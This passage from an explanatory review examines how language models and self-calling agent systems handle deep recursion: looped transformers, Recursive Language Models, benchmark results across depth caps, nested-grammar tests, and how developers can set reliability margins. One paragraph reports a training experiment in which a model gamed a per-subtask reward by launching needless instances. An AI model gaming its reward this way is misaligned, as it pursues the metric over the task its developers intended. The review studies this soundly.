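Varying the number of passes narrowed the spread between runs on every task but lowered the best score on two of them. Kuo and colleagues also trained models to stop on their own. This cut the spread to between 2.7 and 3.6 points and gave the highest scores on three tasks. On copying it gave the lowest score, 43.2%, so the method extrapolated poorly there even though its runs scored similarly.

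### How far a trained loop can go

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove limits for one simple kind of looped model. Given a set of points, some joined by lines, the model must decide for every pair whether a route connects them. Each pass triples the length of route the model can trace, so three passes cover routes of up to 27 lines and six cover up to 729.

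If training produced a perfect rule, extra passes would never hurt. But after a limited number of training passes the traced routes still contain some error, and training reduces its effect by pulling the state slightly towards a uniform one in which every pair looks the same. After t passes the state is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

where P is a matrix describing the points and lines, E is the uniform matrix, and γ is a learned number just below 1. The factor in front of the bracket sets how much of the real structure survives. Its exponent roughly triples with every pass, so the loss is negligible for a while and then sudden.

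In the paper's illustration, a model trained with three passes on chains of four points solved chains of 16 points with six passes. With too few passes it missed real connections, and with too many it reported false ones. Applied to this example, the formulas give a surviving share of the structure of 99.98% after three passes and 99.4% after six, then a sharp drop to 61% after ten and 22% after eleven. The theorem guarantees fully correct answers with six to ten passes.

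The width of this window depends on how many passes the model made in training, compared with how many its training problems needed. For long chains, the guarantee extends to almost the square of the training length if the two numbers are equal, and to almost the fourth power if the model made one more pass than needed. The evaluator can choose a suitable number of test passes from the training problems alone.

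These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The model has a simplified form of attention and none of the other usual parts of a transformer layer. Training starts from symmetric parameters and reaches the optimum for the whole distribution of problems, not just a finite sample. The test problems have the same total number of points as the training problems. The optimum can also be hard to reach. From one ordinary starting point, models trained with up to four passes reached it, while those trained with six or eight stayed close to where they began. Yang and colleagues leave open whether other tasks have a similar window.

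## Systems in which a model calls itself

A self-calling system repeats the whole model instead of a block of its layers. Each new instance has its own context window, so the system can work with far more text, but each call can also introduce errors by misstating the task or garbling the result. Published results differ on whether a second or third level of calls helps. Much of the difference comes from how researchers trained the models and what software they put around them.

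### Recursive Language Models

The best-known design is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which Zhang and colleagues built for prompts too long for a model to read at once. The full prompt stays in a variable in a Python session, outside the model's text window:

1. The program tells the model how long the prompt is, shows it the beginning and explains how to reach the rest.
2. The model writes code that inspects the prompt, cuts it up or calls a model on the pieces.
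3. The program runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of anything it prints. The full results stay in variables.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model gives a final answer. This can be the contents of a variable, and so longer than anything the model could write out.

In one test task, the model received 787 questions with the users who had asked them, and had to list every pair of users who had both asked certain kinds of question. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, called itself to classify the questions in batches of 100. It then used ordinary code to pick out 131 users and list all 8,515 pairs of them. But it repeated the process several times and then wrote out a different, wrong answer instead of returning this list.

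The default maximum depth is 1, so the called models have no Python session of their own. The first version of the paper left greater depths to later work, but the revised version tests caps from 0 to 3. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls. CodeQA asks about large collections of program code, and BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying almost every line of a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing almost every pair of entries. These are the scores in percent:

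| Model and task | Cap 0 | Cap 1 | Cap 2 | Cap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
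| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Raising the depth cap from 1 to 3 lifted GPT-5's average from 66.8 to 71.0. The whole gain came from OOLONG-Pairs, which has only 20 questions. Zhang and colleagues write that Qwen3-Coder did worse on average at greater depths, but the drop was only 1.5 points, the net result of a large loss on OOLONG and a large gain on BrowseComp-Plus. The gain is better supported than the loss because BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions and OOLONG has 50.

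The paper attributes the losses to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder's code contained many more of them than GPT-5's, and a higher cap lets more instances write code. This explanation is plausible for OOLONG but doesn't account for why the same model improved so much on BrowseComp-Plus.

### Wang's test at depth 2

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, had already tested depth 2 with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on OOLONG and a simple search for a number hidden in unrelated text. "Direct" means the model read the prompt in the usual way.

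| Model and task | Direct | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, hidden number | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi, hidden number | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Running times rose steeply with recursion depth. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find a hidden number directly, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi averaged 545.5 seconds at depth 2. Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink", a term also used when looped networks lose a correct answer after too many passes.

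Wang found three kinds of failure in the logs:

- **Answering from memory.** Asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20 and so on) instead of searching the text.
- **Returning code.** Kimi returned a Python print command instead of the answer. The published example comes from depth 1, so a second level wasn't needed to cause it.
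- **Endless checking.** DeepSeek at depth 2 spent over 12 minutes on one OOLONG question, writing out its steps at length and making new calls to verify answers it already had.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence about the effect of depth. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 problems, so DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 70% means 14 correct answers instead of 17. If depth made no difference, scores on two independent sets of 20 problems would differ by at least that much about 45% of the time. Wang used the same 20 problems at both depths, which is a more sensitive comparison. But even if only three answers changed between right and wrong, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The other differences between depths 1 and 2 are at most two problems.

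DeepSeek's drop from 20 correct answers with direct reading to 14 at depth 2 would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that self-calling hurts accuracy on an easy task than that adding a second level does. The OOLONG prompts had at most 65,536 tokens, and Kimi could handle them well without help, so splitting them up could improve its results very little.

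DeepSeek's direct score of 0% on OOLONG is misleading. According to Wang's debugging notes, the model had found the answers but gave them in long explanations instead of the required format. The rise from 0% to 42.1% at depth 1 therefore can't be read as a gain in reasoning. Kimi nearly received false zeros too. All its self-calling runs failed at first because the software couldn't find the answers among the markers around the model's reasoning, and Wang had to add a function to remove those markers.

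The increase in running time is much larger than the changes in accuracy, but a few very long runs can dominate an average over 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues saw such runs in their tests. Their software also runs calls one at a time, so running independent calls in parallel would be faster.

### Training a model to delegate

Neither Wang's models nor the ones in the table of caps were specifically trained to call themselves. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to delegate, what to ask for and how to combine the results. The same model ran at every level of delegation. Each instance received a reward for its own part of the task, so it could get credit for useful work even if the whole task failed.

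Gandhi and colleagues' main test, TextCraft-Synth, is a crafting game with invented items. Making an item may require ingredients that the player also has to make, and these may need further ingredients. Easy tasks have two or three levels of crafting, medium tasks four to six and hard tasks seven to nine. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium tasks only, with a depth cap of 6, and then tested it with a cap of 12. For comparison, they trained the same model to do the tasks without calling itself. In one version of the comparison, both models had a text window of only 8,000 tokens. In the other, both had 40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in testing, enough for every task.

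| Difficulty | Alone, small window | Self-calling, small window | Alone, large window | Self-calling, large window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Medium | 17% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| Hard | 0% | 88% | 20% | 88% |

The self-calling model delegated up to ten levels deep, which was deeper than training had allowed. The hard tasks were also deeper than its training tasks, so it showed depth extrapolation in two senses. The model working alone did not match the self-calling model even with extra attempts. Given 25 tries at each hard task, with any success counted, it still solved only 48%.

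On hard tasks that both models solved, the self-calling model was also more efficient. It took 73 seconds, compared with 180 for the lone model, and used about a seventh of the tokens. Most of its calls ran in parallel, and no instance had to reread a long history. On DeepDive, a set of web research questions whose steps depend on one another, the self-calling model was 18 times slower. It answered 20 of 50 questions and the lone model answered 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

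The crafting game suits this method unusually well because every subtask is a smaller version of the whole task, and a program can check whether each one succeeded. Gandhi and colleagues note that many real tasks instead break into different kinds of subtasks, such as searching, writing and debugging.

In a later test, this training was not enough for the hardest tasks. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained the same model with the same method, but with depth capped at 3, and tested it on four levels of difficulty. It solved 99.1% of easy tasks, 89.1% of medium, 70.3% of hard and 3.4% of "extreme" ones. The version of their own training method that worked best on this game raised the scores on hard and extreme tasks to 79.9% and 11.5%. The limits on depth and on steps (at most 20 per instance) may partly explain the sharp drop on extreme tasks.

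Lyu and colleagues also tested the model without training. Allowing it to call itself raised the share of tasks it solved from 13.8% to 26.8% on medium tasks, and from 0% to 0.5% on hard ones. Almost all the improvement on hard tasks therefore came from training.

### What recursion can compute in principle

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, ask what self-calling adds if the model never makes a mistake. Their measure is S, the length of the longest text that any one instance has to read. This counts only what *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* terms the active frame. Instances that are waiting for an answer can be stored elsewhere, so they don't count towards S. Leaving out constant factors, the results are:

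| System | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One instance that keeps all its working | Any that take S steps, and none that take much more than S² |
| A fixed number of levels | Those that need a memory of size S |
| Unlimited levels | Those that take a number of steps exponential in S |

A single instance that regularly replaces its work so far with a summary can also solve everything in the middle row. If the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, the last row contains problems that the middle row does not.

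Unlimited depth helps because it lets a system recompute information instead of storing it. Suppose a long calculation uses far more memory than fits in the text window, and the system needs the contents of memory cell 7 after step 1,000. It can call an instance to work this out from the contents of a few cells after step 999. That instance calls others to find those contents, which they work out from cells after step 998, and so on back to the input. Each instance needs to hold only the input, a step number and a cell number, which are short even when the calculation is very long. But the chain of calls can be as long as the calculation, so the required depth may be exponential.

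Yang and colleagues also prove that no arrangement of prompts, tools and calls can exceed these limits, provided the tools are not themselves more powerful. Caps of 1, 2 and 3 all belong in the middle row, so the theory gives no reason to expect a third level to let a system solve a new class of problems, although it may still improve accuracy. The theorems also assume that each instance can read an input as long as the original problem, whereas RLMs are meant for cases where it cannot.

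In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues trained three versions of the same small transformer to search for winning moves in Go on a 4 × 4 board. A search counted as correct only if the model reproduced every step. On searches like those in training, the self-calling version got 91.8% right, the version with ordinary written steps 73.4%, and a version that could erase and summarise its working 71.0%. On longer searches, the self-calling version still did best, but its accuracy fell by more than half, to 38.5%. The other two fell to 1.0% and 5.6% respectively.

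### Permitted depth and actual depth

A system can stop short of its depth cap. Gandhi and colleagues set a cap of 2 for Oolong-Real, a set of questions about long game transcripts, but nearly all successful runs used only one level. A model that writes code can split a text of 10 million tokens into 100 pieces in one step, so it doesn't need to split the text into ten pieces and then split each of those into ten. In the crafting game, by contrast, the depth of the calls closely followed the depth of the task.

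A score at "depth 3" may therefore come largely from runs that stopped at depth 1. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5's average cost per question in the RLM tests was $0.33 with a depth cap of 1, $0.33 with 2 and $0.39 with 3. If most runs had used every permitted level, the cost would probably have risen more. An evaluator can check this by logging the greatest depth each run reaches.

The log can also show that the cap is too low. On DeepDive, where the cap was 4, the self-calling model reached an average depth of 2.9 on questions that both it and the lone model answered, but 4 on questions that only it answered. The runs in the second group all reached the cap, so a higher cap might have produced a higher score.

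A depth cap prevents an endless chain in which each instance passes its whole task to a new one. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system with a default cap of 3 for this reason. In an RLM, an instance at the cap can still delegate part of its task, but the program sends the request to an ordinary model, which has to answer without a Python session. If that part is too hard to solve without one, the failure is due to the cap as well as the model.

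A cap on depth does not limit the number of calls at each level. If every instance makes ten calls, a cap of 3 allows 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 calls. If every instance makes 100, the same cap allows over a million. Even with only one level, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its prompt. Small error rates also compound over many calls, as they do over the moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

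Training can make this worse. In one experiment, Gandhi and colleagues gave the model a bonus for each subtask that a new instance completed. The model learned to launch more and more instances on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps. Basing the bonus on the *share* of subtasks completed avoided the problem. A depth cap would not have prevented it, because the extra calls could all be on one level. A cap also doesn't stop a single instance from checking the same answer for 12 minutes.

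Systems in use therefore also need limits on total calls, steps, time and money. Any of these limits can create a false threshold, just as an output budget can, so an evaluator should record which limit, if any, ended each failed run.

### How the surrounding program moves the threshold

A model's scaffold, meaning the program and instructions around it, can change its score even at the same permitted depth. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on problems that require applying written rules, such as calculating tax from a statute or an airline's baggage fees. It compared a direct prompt, a scaffold called Terminus-KIRA that lets one instance search the rules with ordinary computer commands, and an RLM with up to 10 rounds of code and 50 calls.

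| Scaffold | Tax amounts | Baggage fees | Yes-or-no tax questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 54.3% | 86.3% | 70.0 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 69.2% | 88.9% | 74.8 |
| RLM | 11.4% | 12.5% | 68.3 |

The last column gives an F1 score, which combines missed answers and false alarms. With the RLM, GPT-5.1 lost most of its accuracy on the two numerical tasks. It did better with Terminus-KIRA than with no scaffold, so access to tools was not the problem. One possible reason for the loss is that a rule and its exceptions are often far apart in a statute, and cutting up the text can separate them. The limits of 10 rounds and 50 calls may also have ended some runs too early. On the yes-or-no questions, the RLM lowered GPT-5.1's score only slightly and raised Qwen3-Coder's from 59.1 to 69.7.

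Changing only an RLM's instructions can have a large effect on its score. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long problems made of interdependent parts. It solved 38.7% on its own, 50.6% as an RLM with a cap of 1, and 65.6% as the same RLM with advice on how to divide the work. In mathematics, it scored 26.0% on its own, 5.6% as an RLM without advice, and 32.0% as an RLM with advice. Similar advice without the RLM lowered GPT-5.2's overall score to 28.6%, so the advice helped only when combined with the RLM.

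A failure threshold for a self-calling system therefore depends on the model, its training and its scaffold. Wang's results don't show that two levels are too many for language models in general, and Gandhi and colleagues' ten levels don't carry over to an untrained model or a different task. Anyone who changes the model, retrains it or rewrites its instructions needs to measure the threshold again.

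## Why success within the tested range can overstate reliability

Many tests end before the model fails, so the evaluator sees only good scores. These scores support a claim of general reliability, including on problems deeper than any in the test, only if several assumptions about the model and the tasks it will be given also hold.

### The argument from tested to untested depths

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

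1. The model scored well at every tested depth.
2. The test had enough problems for those scores to be close to the model's true success rates.
3. The model solves deeper problems by the same method.
4. Its error rate per step stays the same at greater depths.
5. The problems it will meet in use resemble the ones in the test.
6. So the model will be reliable in use.

The conclusion has to name a depth, because any constant error rate per step brings success close to zero on a long enough chain.

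Three imaginary models illustrate what can go wrong. Model A carries out each step correctly 99.5% of the time and model B 99.9% of the time. Model C matches B for the first 20 steps, but from then on gets only 98% of steps right. These are their chances of finishing a chain without an error:

| Steps | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
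| 50 | 78% | 95% | 53% |
| 100 | 61% | 90% | 19% |

Suppose an evaluator gives A and B 20 problems each at 10 steps. A gets at least 19 right 74% of the time and B 98% of the time, so both will usually meet a 95% pass mark. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 290 problems per model at 10 steps, but only about 30 at 100 steps. Deeper problems are more informative here because the small difference per step adds up over more steps.

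A model that solves all 20 test problems at 10 steps could still have a true success rate of only 86% at that length. If so, and if its error rate per step is constant, it would complete only 22% of 100-step chains.

Testing more problems at 10 steps would distinguish A from B but not B from C, because B and C are identical up to step 20. Only chains longer than 20 steps can distinguish them.

A real model could behave like C if it used a different method on deeper problems, for example because it had memorised the shallow ones. Researchers can sometimes test for this by looking inside the model, as Liang and colleagues did with looped models. But a model can keep its method and still lose accuracy, as those models did on longer chains. An evaluator also cannot rely on a similar model's results to predict performance on deeper problems, because models of the same design from separate training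 runs can perform similarly within the trained range and very differently beyond it.

The test problems may also lack features of real work, such as conflicting premises. Several models that followed plain chains of 128 steps failed as soon as two premises conflicted, and testing longer plain chains would not have revealed this weakness.

The argument for extrapolating is stronger over short distances. Model A loses about one percentage point between 10 steps and 12, and even model C loses only two points in the first step or so past the range where it does well. Extrapolating from 10 steps to 100 depends much more heavily on the assumptions.

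### Nested grammar as a test case

Nested clauses are the classic example of recursion in human language. Researchers have drawn conclusions from models' successes and failures with them, and both kinds of conclusion have turned out to be too broad.

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences with one clause inside another. In "The letters that the boy reads are old", the inner verb "reads" has to agree with "boy" and the outer verb "are" with "letters". A model was correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so chance was 50%. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb.

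The team then added three words between the inner subject and its verb, as in "The letters that the boy near the windows reads are old". When the inner subject was singular and the nouns on both sides were plural, as here, all the models now picked the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time.

Both versions have the same nesting depth, so the experiment varied length. Still, a near-perfect score clearly did not carry over to a slightly different problem. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers have a shortcoming in recursive processing. That is harder to defend, because the GPT-2 models stayed above chance in the mirror-image condition, with a plural inner subject between singular nouns, and made more errors on singular subjects throughout. A bias towards plural verbs may explain part of the failure.

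The paper's title also compares the models with people, who had scored above chance in an earlier study. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) notes that those people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. In a 2022 reply, Lampinen gave models some practice too, by putting two or eight example sentences in the prompts of two Chinchilla models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on several levels of nesting. According to Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), the smaller model did at least as well as people with two examples and outperformed them on the more complex sentences. The larger model outperformed people on almost all of them, and both models improved further with eight examples.

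The improvement from two examples to eight must come from the prompt, because the models were the same. Size probably matters as well, since the largest GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion parameters. Lakretz and colleagues had found a real failure, but in small models that were given no examples.

People find some of these structures hard too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of such tests, cites an experiment in which models had to choose between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The models scored at or near the maximum on most kinds of grammar. The exception was centre embedding, in which a clause sits in the middle of another clause. Both models and people scored close to chance on it.

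In *Large Language Models and (Non-)Linguistic Recursion*, Dąbkowski and Beguš (2023) draw a broad conclusion from GPT-4's success, suggesting that it may be the first language model with a recursive ability not confined to a single domain. They asked GPT-4 to find recursion in eleven short sentences and then to add one and two further levels to the recursive ones. It did this well, and its deepest result had three clauses nested in the middle of a sentence. It also produced recursive pictures, including one with seven levels of shrinking triangles.

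The tasks Dąbkowski and Beguš used were too few and too shallow to show that GPT-4 handles recursion reliably, and they didn't vary depth systematically. Dąbkowski and Beguš also repeated prompts and reported some of the better answers without measuring how often GPT-4 failed. For one sentence with a chain of possessives, GPT-4 needed two rounds of prompting to improve an incorrect diagram. The seven levels of triangles are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-4 only wrote a short function that calls itself, and the typesetting software ran it and drew the levels.

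A larger test by the same researchers and a colleague gave less favourable results. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, revised 2025), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes tested four models on 30 new sentences with various kinds of recursion, including centre embedding one and two levels deep. Three linguistics students graded the answers. GPT-4 correctly diagrammed the structure of only about 36% of the sentences, while OpenAI's o1 managed 87%. The revised paper now suggests that o1, rather than GPT-4, may be the first model able to analyse language as linguists do.

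### When meaning replaces structure

Neither of those tests went beyond three levels of centre embedding. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested up to six levels and checked whether the models were following the grammar at all. A reader can guess who meowed in "The cat that the dog chased meowed" without parsing the sentence. The paper therefore also used implausible sentences with the same structure, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", where guessing from meaning gives the wrong answer.

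They wrote 30 sentences of each kind at each level and asked six types of question about every person, animal or vehicle in them. The easiest questions asked who did what. These are the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the easy questions, without its reasoning mode:

| Nested clauses | Plausible sentences | Implausible sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% |
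| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% |

An evaluator who tested only plausible sentences would have seen accuracy level off after the third clause and might have expected it to hold at seven or eight. The results on implausible sentences suggest that much of that accuracy depended on familiar meanings. Testing only one or two levels would have shown just a small difference between the two kinds of sentence.

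Madhusudan and colleagues interpret the widening gap as the point where models stop using grammar and rely on meaning. The models may instead use both at every depth, with grammar contributing less as the sentences get harder. In either case, the good scores at six levels came partly from using meaning rather than following the nesting, so they would not carry over to text with unfamiliar content.

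The effect of plausibility depended on the question. Claude did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences when counting the participants or answering questions such as what the startled animal did. Averaged over all question types and the three models tested, the gap was a little over nine points at level six. On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, the models did better with implausible sentences, though they scored only around 20%.

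With its reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did nearly as well on implausible sentences as on plausible ones when the questions were easy, scoring 91.9% and 94.6% at level six. It still got only about 60% of the hardest questions right at that level. Whether the model "can handle six nested clauses" therefore depends on the content of the sentences, the kind of question and whether it may reason first.

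### Similar scores that separate under stress

Putting several questions into one prompt can also expose differences between models that look equally good. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) did this with existing test questions. It tested 34 models on seven sets of questions and rotated the questions so that each appeared equally often in every position.

The table gives results for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The last column averages the scores for prompts with three, five, seven and nine problems.

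| Model | One problem per prompt | Several problems per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 97.2% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.6% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 93.8% | 83.3% |
| AReaL-boba-RL-7B | 95.0% | 60.8% |

With 500 problems, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about two points, so the first column barely distinguishes the models. In the second column, they differ by up to 31 points. AReaL-boba-RL-7B scores slightly higher than OpenThinker2-7B in the first column but more than 20 points lower in the second.

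The problems are independent, and the score is the share of single problems answered correctly. The drop therefore does not come from multiplying success rates, as it would in a chain of dependent steps. A model that treated each problem as if it were alone would score the same in both columns.

Pan and colleagues examined errors on a harder set of competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 often skipped problems, usually after concentrating on the first one. Light-R1-7B, a smaller model, often repeated the same phrase endlessly or ran out of output tokens, which together accounted for 48.9% of its errors. Raising the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 made almost no difference, which makes sense because a model stuck in a loop can use up any number of tokens.

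The size of the drop also depended on how difficult the problems were. When given several problems at once, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost less than half a point on GSM8K, which tests grade-school arithmetic, but fell from 54.2% to 16.5% on competition problems from AIME 2024. A user who sends only batches of easy questions would hardly notice this weakness.

REST measures how well a model divides its effort between separate tasks, which is different from nesting, so a model that does well on it might still fail on deep problems. However, near-maximum scores on single questions barely predicted the large differences between models when they handled several tasks at once. An evaluator can expect near-maximum scores at shallow depths to be similarly poor predictors of differences at greater depths.

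### When failure at great depth matters little

A failure can also matter less than it seems. If users never send problems deeper than four levels, a threshold at twelve may have no practical importance. This depends on how deep real problems are, and linguists have measured that depth for clauses.

Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real examples of repeated centre embedding from seven European languages. The deepest in writing had three levels, and speech contained practically none. No example had one object relative clause nested inside another, as in "the rat the cat the dog chased killed". Madhusudan and colleagues used this pattern from their second level upwards. Their results help show how models process structure, but a low score at level five does not mean that a model will misread ordinary text such as a newspaper.

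Clauses nest more deeply when each new one comes at the end, as in "Ana said that Ben thought that Cleo had left". According to *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, a study of English, Finnish, German and Swedish, writers avoid more than three levels of this nesting in simple styles and five in complex ones. Each additional level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth.

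The sevenfold drop per level may not continue at greater depths. If it did, sentences with ten levels would be about 40 million times rarer than sentences with one, and a model's failure on them would hardly matter. But assuming that it does is the same leap from a tested range to an untested one. In *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) ran an automatic parser over more than 500 million sentences in 17 languages, from Wikipedia and in some cases news sites. Counting all kinds of embedded clause, they found that frequency fell quickly over the first few levels and then more slowly, with no sharp cutoff at depths of up to 20.

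Some of the deepest sentences were garbled tables, and there was no estimate of the parser's error rate, so very deep sentences are probably rarer than measured. But a system that processes web pages will also encounter garbled tables and has to handle them.

Comparable counts do not seem to exist for program code or for tasks that models delegate. The nearest evidence is indirect. On long game transcripts, successful runs of Gandhi and colleagues' self-calling system rarely used the second level they were allowed. Developers can collect their own figures fairly easily, because a program can measure the nesting of code or log the depth of each call.

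Rare deep problems can still cause a large share of the failures. Suppose 90% of a system's tasks are shallow and fail 0.5% of the time, 9% are of medium depth and fail 3% of the time, and 1% are deep and fail 60% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 3% + 0.01 × 60% = 1.32%

Most users would correctly call this system reliable for their own tasks, but the deepest 1% of tasks cause 45% of the failures. Average reliability is a poor guide if those tasks are also the most important ones, or if a hostile user can submit deep problems on purpose.

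Tools can also make a failure at great depth irrelevant, as the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi showed. For example, ProLong's problems are already written in Prolog, so a model with an interpreter could run them. A threshold measured without tools matters most when the model will have to work without them or check a tool's output itself.

Failures on deep problems can sometimes help estimate how often a model fails on shallow ones. If a model completes half of its 693-step chains and its error rate per step is constant, it gets 99.9% of steps right and should fail about 1% of 10-step chains. Confirming that rate directly would take hundreds of problems. But the estimate depends on the same assumptions as before. If errors become more common late in a chain, the model will fail on fewer short chains than estimated.

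### Choosing a margin

The table lists some common results with the claims they justify.

| Result | Claim it supports | What a broader claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 correct at depth 10 | At least 86% success at depth 10 on such problems, with 95% confidence | More problems to show a higher rate, and deeper ones to show a greater range |
| Very few errors in hundreds of problems at each depth up to 20 | Reliability up to depth 20 under the test conditions | Evidence that real tasks resemble the test |
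| Good scores at twice the training depth | A method that extends beyond the training examples | Tests at the depth in question, since accuracy may still decline |
| Low scores at depth 12 | Unreliability at depth 12 under the test conditions | Evidence about the cause, before drawing conclusions about shallower problems or use with tools |

To use a model safely, a developer also needs a margin between the recursion depths that will occur in use and the depth where the model fails. Engineers often express such margins as ratios, such as the factor of 1.5 for helicopters. There is no agreed factor for language models, and the right one depends on how steeply accuracy falls as recursion gets deeper.

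Suppose a model's 50% threshold is some multiple of the greatest depth in use, on chains where depth equals the number of steps. The table compares a constant error rate with the simplest form of the accumulating-noise formula that Raju and Netrapalli used for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Threshold divided by depth in use | Success in use, constant error rate | Success in use, accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
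| 2 | 71% | 94% |
| 3 | 79% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 93% | over 99.9% |

A threefold margin would be ample for one model and dangerous for the other. If the error rate is constant, the horizon formula implies that a developer who needs 99% success would have to stay at or below 1/69 of the 50% threshold. It is safer to measure the threshold at the success rate the work requires and use the 50% figure as a rough guide to where to look.

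A developer could set the margin in this way:

1. **Measure the depth of real tasks.** If none of 300 randomly chosen tasks is deeper than six levels, up to 1% of all tasks could still be deeper, by the rule of three. For a system that handles 10,000 tasks a day, that could mean 100 a day.
2. **Choose the required success rate.** This depends on what a failure costs and whether anyone would notice it.
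3. **Test at the greatest expected depth.** Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 problems without an error, with the same tools, prompt and output budget as in use.
4. **Keep going deeper.** If success stays at the required level for several more levels, small differences between the test and real tasks are less likely to cause trouble. If it drops on the next level, the limit should be lower.
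5. **Enforce the limit.** The software can measure each task's depth where possible and send deeper ones to a conventional program or a person.

The margin needs rechecking after any change to the model or its setup, or when users start sending different work. Repeating the full search each time would take a lot of testing, but a short test at the limit can detect a serious decline. If a model normally gets 99% of problems right at the limit, it will make five or more errors on 100 new problems less than 1% of the time. If its success rate has dropped to 90%, it will make five or more errors about 98% of the time, and the developer will know to run the full search again.
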